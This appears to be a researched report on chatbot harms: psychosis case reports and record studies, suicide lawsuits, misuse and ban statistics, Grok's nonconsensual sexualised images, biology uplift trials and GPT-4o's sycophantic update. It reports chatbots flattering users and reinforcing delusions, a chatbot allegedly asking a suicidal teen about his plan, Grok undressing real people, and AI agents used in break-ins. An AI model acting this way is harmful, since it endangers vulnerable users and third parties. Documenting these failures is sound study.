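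Use grew more slowly in the United States than worldwide, so growth in use may not explain the whole increase. Doctors also had more reason to ask about chatbots once the press began reporting on "AI psychosis" in 2025. To show that GPT-4o was to blame, researchers would need to know which model each patient used and how many other people were using it. The Vanderbilt search matched the word "ChatGPT" for only 15 of the 28 patients, so some of the others may have used a different company's chatbot.

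A keyword search finds only what a patient mentioned and a doctor wrote down. Most doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, and a patient who believes a chatbot has entrusted them with a secret may not volunteer it. The search would also miss a note that a patient "spends every night on the computer", as well as anyone who recovered at home or went to another hospital. But even if the notes had recorded only one case in ten, the true total would have been 280 patients, or 0.13%.

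In 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, warned that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to them. He and two colleagues later searched more than ten million notes from a regional psychiatric service for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested at their request. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients.

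| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose records were searched | 215,712 | Nearly 54,000 |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Harm the researchers looked for | Psychosis linked to a chatbot | Any possible harm from a chatbot |
| Patients possibly harmed | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (about 0.07%) |
| Other use | 17 neutral | 32 for information, support or company; 20 for practical tasks |

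Worsened delusions were the most common harm in the 38 Danish cases, but they accounted for only 11 of them, or about 0.02% of all the patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in five, patients with eating disorders used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few others involved mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The Vanderbilt study looked only at psychosis, so it left out most of these harms.

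More patients used chatbots constructively (52) than may have been harmed by them (38), but these counts are weak evidence of the overall balance of benefit and harm, because a doctor is more likely to write down that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion than that it helped someone plan meals. Østergaard and his colleagues also caution that the 38 might have got worse even without a chatbot.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had read about "AI psychosis" in the news and expected a wave of patients, but it never came. His experience is consistent with Vanderbilt's. Even after GPT-4o's release, Vanderbilt's very large centre recorded about one case a month, so a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none.

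### Why OpenAI's estimate is so much higher

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate. Vanderbilt's rate should have been the higher of the two. Its patients were already receiving mental health care, so they should be more prone to psychosis than the average ChatGPT user, and the study covered more than three years, while OpenAI's figure covers one week.

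Vanderbilt's figure is lower mainly because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted users whose messages contained possible signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to it. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT that his neighbours are following him would be included in OpenAI's figure. He would be included in Vanderbilt's only if he was a patient there, his clinical notes mentioned the chatbot, and the raters thought it was linked to his psychosis.

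A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions can matter. At OpenAI's rate, 700 of every million users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT is making matters worse for one in ten of them, that is 70 people. If half of those people see a psychiatrist and one in five of their records mentions the chatbot, a search of the records would find seven of the 70.

Nobody knows the real proportions. The Vanderbilt figure is best read as a count of the cases that doctors noticed, and it probably misses many. OpenAI's figure is a rough estimate of how many people may be talking to ChatGPT while seriously ill, and false alarms may have inflated it. The Danish study's 0.07% is the share of psychiatric patients with any recorded harm over nearly three years, so its match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence.

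### A woman looking for her brother

A detailed case report can sometimes show how an episode develops, which record searches can't. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a 26-year-old woman referred to as Ms. A. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function, though she had never worked with chatbots. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania.

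Ms. A first used GPT-4o after building up a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

At first ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming available. As she grew more certain that she could talk to him, it told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

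Her delusions cleared with an antipsychotic drug, and she went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked to it at length about a romantic interest. Three months after her first episode, having lost sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She recovered again after a three-day stay.

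Because the doctors could read her chat logs, the case gives unusually good evidence of how the delusion developed. Ms. A introduced the idea about her brother. ChatGPT resisted it at first, then helped her build on it. Technical knowledge did not protect her, or Blake Lemoine before her.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused her psychosis is much weaker. Severe lack of sleep can bring on psychosis, and so, more rarely, can stimulants. Her delusions disappeared after treatment and came back when she was using ChatGPT heavily again, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Pierre and colleagues conclude only that new psychosis can emerge during immersive chatbot use, which could be true even if the chatbot isn't the cause.

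### A man with no history of mental illness

A Danish case lacks several of these complications. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development and gradually turned to deeply personal matters.

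Within eight weeks of intense use, he developed severe mania (a state of extreme energy and elevated or irritable mood) and delusions centred on the tariffs the United States had announced in April 2025. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

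His behaviour became increasingly erratic, and he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Doctors there found no physical illness or history of drug use. They gave him sedatives against his will, and his symptoms gradually faded after he left. Seven months later he had no psychiatric symptoms and was working full-time.

This case is stronger evidence than Ms. A's that someone without an obvious risk factor can develop severe delusions during heavy chatbot use. Munkholm and Østergaard say it also supports the view that chatbots can lead to such delusions. But a first manic episode often comes at about this man's age, sometimes without any clear trigger. Mania also makes people talk and write more, so some of his intense use may have been an early symptom. His seven healthy months are encouraging, though people with bipolar disorder can go much longer between episodes.

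Both cases show ChatGPT reinforcing delusions as they grew, and it is reasonable to suspect that this makes an episode worse. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a test in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to such prompts. It is harder to tell whether either person would have stayed well without ChatGPT, because each report describes one person, with no comparison.

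Other reports show how hard it can be to separate a chatbot's influence from other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot going back three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But by the time she reached hospital, she also had a cold, a slight fever, a racing heart, total insomnia and confusion that came and went, which could point to a physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors thought the chatbot had influenced how the patient behaved and engaged with treatment, but they did not consider it the main cause.

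A chatbot can also do harm even when its answers are correct. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist in training who helped report Ms. A's case, described a colleague's patient who worries about her health. She asks ChatGPT about an ache or pain up to 20 times a day. Each time, it sensibly tells her that the symptom sounds normal and when to call a doctor. A friend would notice the repetition, but the chatbot keeps reassuring her, which may make her anxiety worse.

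Sarma's group is inviting patients to share their chat logs to compare them with their medical histories. The project, which López González describes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, grew out of cases like Ms. A's. Dated logs could show whether signs of illness usually appear before or after heavy use.

### The dispute over the name

Sarma prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis" because the second implies that AI directly causes the illness. One of his patients takes many showers when a manic episode is starting, and the showers are a sign of the mania rather than its cause. Heavy chatbot use may be a similar sign in some people. Or they might have become ill anyway, but a chatbot made the episode worse or brought it on sooner. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability,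 though he says that nobody knows for sure. The Danish case is evidence against that view, but the man may have had an undetected vulnerability.

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, objects to the other half of the term, "psychosis". He says the reports describe delusions but not other features of psychosis, such as hallucinations and disordered thinking. If so, the word makes the condition sound broader than it is. His point fits many of the people in press stories, who seem to have held one strange belief while otherwise thinking clearly. It fits the newer medical reports less well. Ms. A's thoughts were racing and disorganised, the Danish man was severely manic, and the 13-year-old heard voices. Doctors see people who are ill enough to need them, so their cases are likely to include more symptoms than the cases journalists find.

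The name "AI psychosis" could affect treatment, because a doctor who accepts it as an explanation might stop looking for other causes, such as a drug, an infection or bipolar disorder. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats even "AI-associated psychosis" as a description, not a diagnosis. It adds that the existing reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. Torous and two co-authors have proposed sorting cases by the AI's role, which is similar to what the Vanderbilt raters did. That would at least separate a person whose delusion is about ChatGPT from one whose delusion grew in conversation with it.

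### Lawsuits over deaths

Court documents contain some of the most detailed accounts of deaths linked to chatbots, but the two sides write their filings to win a case. A complaint sets out a family's allegations, and the company's reply is just as partisan. Most rulings so far have decided only whether and where a case may continue.

Megan Garcia filed one of the first such lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in 2024. She sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the suit alleges that a chatbot used sexually suggestive language with him and asked whether he "had a plan" for suicide. Developers have responded to such suits that restrictions on chatbots would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

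In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product for her liability claims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so the ruling does not show that the chatbot caused the boy's death. News outlets reported in January 2026 that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia, which leaves the cause undecided.

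In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The parents make seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was reviewing the filing and expressed sympathy to the family.

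OpenAI gave its full answer in court that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied causing the death and said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

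Both sides could be describing the same transcripts accurately. Moore and colleagues found that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots usually discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help, but sometimes encouraged self-harm. A hundred referrals to a helpline don't make up for a reply that encourages a boy to die, though such a reply doesn't prove that he would otherwise have lived. His earlier suicidal thoughts make other causes of his death more plausible, but they also put him among the users whom a harmful reply would endanger most.

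### Where the cases stand

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated the Raine case with 11 other suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them together. OpenAI supported the move, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

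By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, filed one of them. He told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). Other plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the reinforcement of delusions among the allegations.

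The lawsuits depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a family suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say its design is defective, citing features such as its memory for intimate details, its human manner and its tendency to agree. The Florida ruling in Garcia's case favours the families' view but does not bind a California court.

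A separate federal suit concerns a mentally ill man who killed his mother and himself. It alleges that ChatGPT's design fed his delusions and led to the violence. OpenAI asked the court to halt or dismiss the suit because a related one was already under way in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that the risk of harm to others may differ from the risk of self-harm, so what OpenAI knew about one might not settle what warnings it should have given about the other. His ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

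Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, after a similar one from Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. That claim depends largely on what OpenAI said and knew, and less on what caused any one death.

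We can't tell from the number of lawsuits how common these harms are. Families sue only if they discover the chats, connect them with the death and find a lawyer, and cases in which a chatbot persuaded someone to call a friend don't lead to lawsuits. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and complete conversations, which outside researchers can't do. If one of these cases reaches trial, it could reveal what OpenAI knew about the risks before it released a model, even if the jury can't be sure what caused a particular death.

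## What incident and misuse reports show about open access

The families in these lawsuits say a chatbot harmed its user. People can also use chatbots to harm others, and a product that accepts any request from anyone gives them many ways to try. Most of the evidence of such misuse comes from providers' reports on accounts they have closed and from investigations after something went wrong.

### Why refusing is hard

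Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell whether a phone has tracking software on it. The user may be a woman who is afraid of her former partner, or the former partner, who wants to know whether she would find the software he installed. A locksmith who is unsure about a request can look at the customer and ask for identification, but the chatbot's provider sees only text and usually can't check what users say about themselves.

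If 10,000 people ask this question and ten of them mean harm, refusing everyone turns away 9,990 people with a good reason to ask, while the other ten may find the answer on a website. Answering is probably the better policy. Refusing makes more sense if the possible harm is very serious, as with a dangerous virus, or if the chatbot would help much more than the website. The provider has to estimate both the harm and the extra help, and can learn little about either from the message.

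Many harmful projects consist largely of harmless requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. In one fraud described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the criminals most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages. A filter that judges one message at a time will let most translations through. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. This should catch more fraud, but it requires the company to monitor users over time.

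Determined users can also sometimes talk a chatbot out of refusing, so refusals probably deter casual users best. Even if the chatbot keeps refusing, the user may go ahead without it. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later messages suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

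### What providers find on their own systems

Many of the cases in OpenAI's reports involve fraud or influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. One network, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men for larger and larger payments. The network also used ChatGPT for ordinary office work, and one user who asked it for tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims.

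The influence operations used AI for only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and most posts got few views. A second Russian operation hired researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices.

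These modest results are consistent with the experiments on political persuasion, because the experiments paid participants to talk to a chatbot, while most of these operators wrote posts for strangers who could scroll past. OpenAI found that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

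AI seems to have made a bigger difference to computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas:

- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons
- distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

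Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is an investigator's judgement, since nobody can observe the same criminals working without AI. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, which are not typical of misuse. Most of the cyber operations involved much more than asking questions in a chat window, so removing the conversational interface would not have prevented them.

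### How many accounts, and what the companies miss

Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for the accounts it bans. The table's earlier figures come from a previous edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but the totals cover every breach of Anthropic's terms, including use from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, so crime may not have risen as much. Google describes operators who register accounts automatically and keep replacing them, so a few people may be responsible for many bans. The share of successful appeals also rose, from about 3% to about 11%, possibly because Anthropic banned more people by mistake or became more willing to reverse its decisions.

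Far fewer accounts are known to have been used for serious crime. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware and similar tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Some abuse is much easier to recognise. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About five in six came from software that compares uploaded files with known abuse images, without having to guess what the user intended.

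A provider can't count the misuse it fails to detect, and the operators it catches may be the careless ones, such as the man who told ChatGPT he was a scammer. It also can't monitor people who switch to another company's model or run one on their own computers. Google's investigators found an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and they believe its makers used AI, but probably not Gemini. Stolen accounts can also hide misuse. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a victim's access to AI for about three weeks, so the activity would at first have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

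Providers rarely learn what happened to the victims either. Messages from the Cambodian network suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

### Grok and the undressing of real people

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began replying to photographs, mostly of women, asking Grok to show the person in a bikini or less. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. It often complied and posted the result publicly under the original picture. As Ghosh and colleagues note, websites that make fake nudes from uploaded photographs also require no technical skill. With Grok, users didn't have to look for such a site, and the victim's followers could see the result.

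Grok produced 4.6 million images over 11 days from 29 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

The three million figure is the broadest estimate, but it isn't a count of victims. The centre counted people in swimwear as sexualised and didn't examine the requests, so its total includes invented people and possibly adults who asked for pictures of themselves. One person may also appear in many images. The estimate for children comes from about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could have moved it by about a fifth in either direction.

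Governments responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January. X first limited image requests on its site to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. In early February, Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok, even after telling it that the people in the photographs had not consented.

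xAI allowed a feature with obvious potential for abuse and restricted it only after a public outcry. The difficulty of guessing what a user intends had little to do with this failure. A provider can't verify consent, but it can refuse all requests to undress people in photographs, and few users with innocent purposes would lose much.

### Whether chatbots help novices do dangerous work

A person can make a fake image just by asking for one, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill. Two experiments have tested how much chatbots help novices with the biology involved.

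The best physical test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial by the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted laboratory tasks that modelled work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with language models.

Among the novices with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks suggested that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for these novices on a typical task, but not a moderate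 one.

Written tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered security-relevant biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, much as in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. Together, the experiments suggest that models from 2025 helped novices much more with knowledge than with laboratory work.

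Both experiments used models that are now old, so neither can show that current ones are safe. The more recent evidence, misuse that Anthropic detected in 2026, has no control group and mostly concerns computer crime, where an AI agent can do the work itself and people don't need practical skill. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says they have safeguards that greatly limit such use. This finding is encouraging, but it covers only activity that the company detected.

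### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

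OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). The company did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

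OpenAI has confirmed that its staff considered referring the account to police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to alert the police, but managers decided against it.

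After the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the account after police released her name, and then gave the police information about it.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company began work on these changes some months before the letter. If the new rules were in force before the shooting, OpenAI apparently did not apply them to accounts it had already closed.

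The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The company has refused to give the province the attacker's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without them, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's reviewers missed a clear threat or read something ambiguous that looks clearer in hindsight.

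It is also uncertain how the police would have responded to a report from OpenAI. They had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned to their owner. A report might have made them take the danger more seriously, or led only to another visit.

### Whether providers should tell the police

The argument for reporting users starts from a legal duty some professionals already have. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens.

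A provider may likewise be the only one that knows of a threat. It already scans conversations for its own purposes, so reporting a danger to life seems a small further step. Banning the user without telling anyone may make matters worse, because the company can no longer monitor a person it considers dangerous.

But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a provider reads messages from more than a billion people, many of whom are writing fiction, joking or venting anger. Reporting one in a million of OpenAI's weekly users would send police 1,200 reports a week, or more than 60,000 a year. Because real plans for violence are rare, most automatic flags for them could be false alarms, as could most flags for signs of psychosis.

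A false alarm can bring armed officers to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals to police could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Fear of being reported may also stop people from confiding violent or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that might have directed them to help. Others may switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can see warning signs. A repressive government could easily use a system for reporting dangerous users to identify its critics.

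These objections are strongest against automatic reporting and much weaker when several trained people have read the messages and remain worried. The account from Tumbler Ridge seems to have been such a case. A reasonable policy would limit reports to threats against life, require human review, and make the company publish how many reports it makes and how many turn out to be justified. In the letter, O'Leary promises to work with the Canadian government on "transparency" about such reports. In June 2026 the government introduced a bill that would require crisis protocols for cases of violence, self-harm or suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

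### What public use has revealed

Open access also exposes faults that companies miss before release. Microsoft had tested both Tay and its Bing chatbot before the public encountered Bing's "Sydney" persona. OpenAI's own tests and a small user trial of its April 2025 ChatGPT update looked good, but within days of the release people were posting examples of absurd flattery.

Public access also lets outsiders check a provider's claims. Researchers could measure sycophancy, wrong medical advice and errors about voting because anyone could use these models. When Google kept LaMDA private, the public had only selected transcripts and the company's own statements.

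Faults found this way sometimes harm the people who discover them. The women whose photographs Grok altered had not agreed to test it. Users also report only what bothers them, so subtler flattery by a chatbot might go unreported for months. Private testing can work better than these examples suggest. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the April update felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were positive.

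A company can get many of the benefits of open access by releasing a product in stages. Sydney's behaviour came to light while Microsoft was still admitting people from a waiting list. But a trial with 10,000 people would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000, which could mean thousands of people after a full release.

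## Safeguards and laws: what has been tested and what has only been required

When someone finds a fault in a chatbot after release, the provider can retrain the model or add protections around it, and legislators can require either. Researchers have tested the models' replies fairly often, the protections much less often, and the effects of the laws hardly at all.

### The rise and retirement of GPT-4o

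OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

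None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the new version measured sycophancy. Some expert testers were uneasy about it, but OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of trial users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear enough that the company rewrote the chatbot's hidden instructions overnight, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block future releases.

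On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work, such as running a creative business. Many also resented having no say in the change. The posts show why some people protested, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't establish how widely users shared these views.

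That September, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. People who valued GPT-4o as a confidant lost it in the conversations where they wanted it most. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so that could have been as many as 900,000 people. Users of the free version couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The announcement set off a second revolt, partly because users found the newer model cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

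The April update clearly shows a conflict between what users like and what is good for them. Trial users liked a model that encouraged rash decisions, much as people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that took their side. The protests are harder to interpret. The protesters wanted the version that OpenAI had restored after April, many for practical reasons. That version may have comforted some of them and been a bad influence on others, but nobody appears to have followed them to find out whether they were better off without it.

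In response, OpenAI also let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic its later models sound. This might satisfy people who missed GPT-4o's manner without bringing back its uncritical agreement, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change how much their chatbots swayed people. But Kirk and colleagues found that people became more attached to a warmer, more relationship-seeking chatbot, and the users most prone to attachment may be the ones who choose more warmth.

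### OpenAI's figures and an outside test

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. OpenAI supported this claim with three kinds of measurement.

| Subject | Fall in substandard replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Share of replies that met the standard in an automated test, August's GPT-5 and the update |
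|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

OpenAI wrote the standards itself, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and a reply that missed one of them was not necessarily dangerous. The company didn't publish how often replies in real use missed the standards to begin with, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The automated tests used conversations chosen because models tended to handle them badly, so their scores don't describe ordinary use.

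The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing of the three because people made them, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They found a substantial improvement over GPT-4o, but that model was already known for its faults.

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes an independent test published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, such as ones expressing suspicion or grandiose beliefs, and 79 neutral messages of similar length and language. They sent all of them to GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated the replies. All three versions often responded inappropriately, or only partly appropriately, to the psychotic messages.

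With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones. That ratio overstates how much more common bad replies were. If 2% of neutral messages had received a poor reply, for example, about 47% of psychotic ones would have. With GPT-5, the odds were nine times as high. According to JAMA Network, GPT-5 did better than the free product, which most people use, and people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor.

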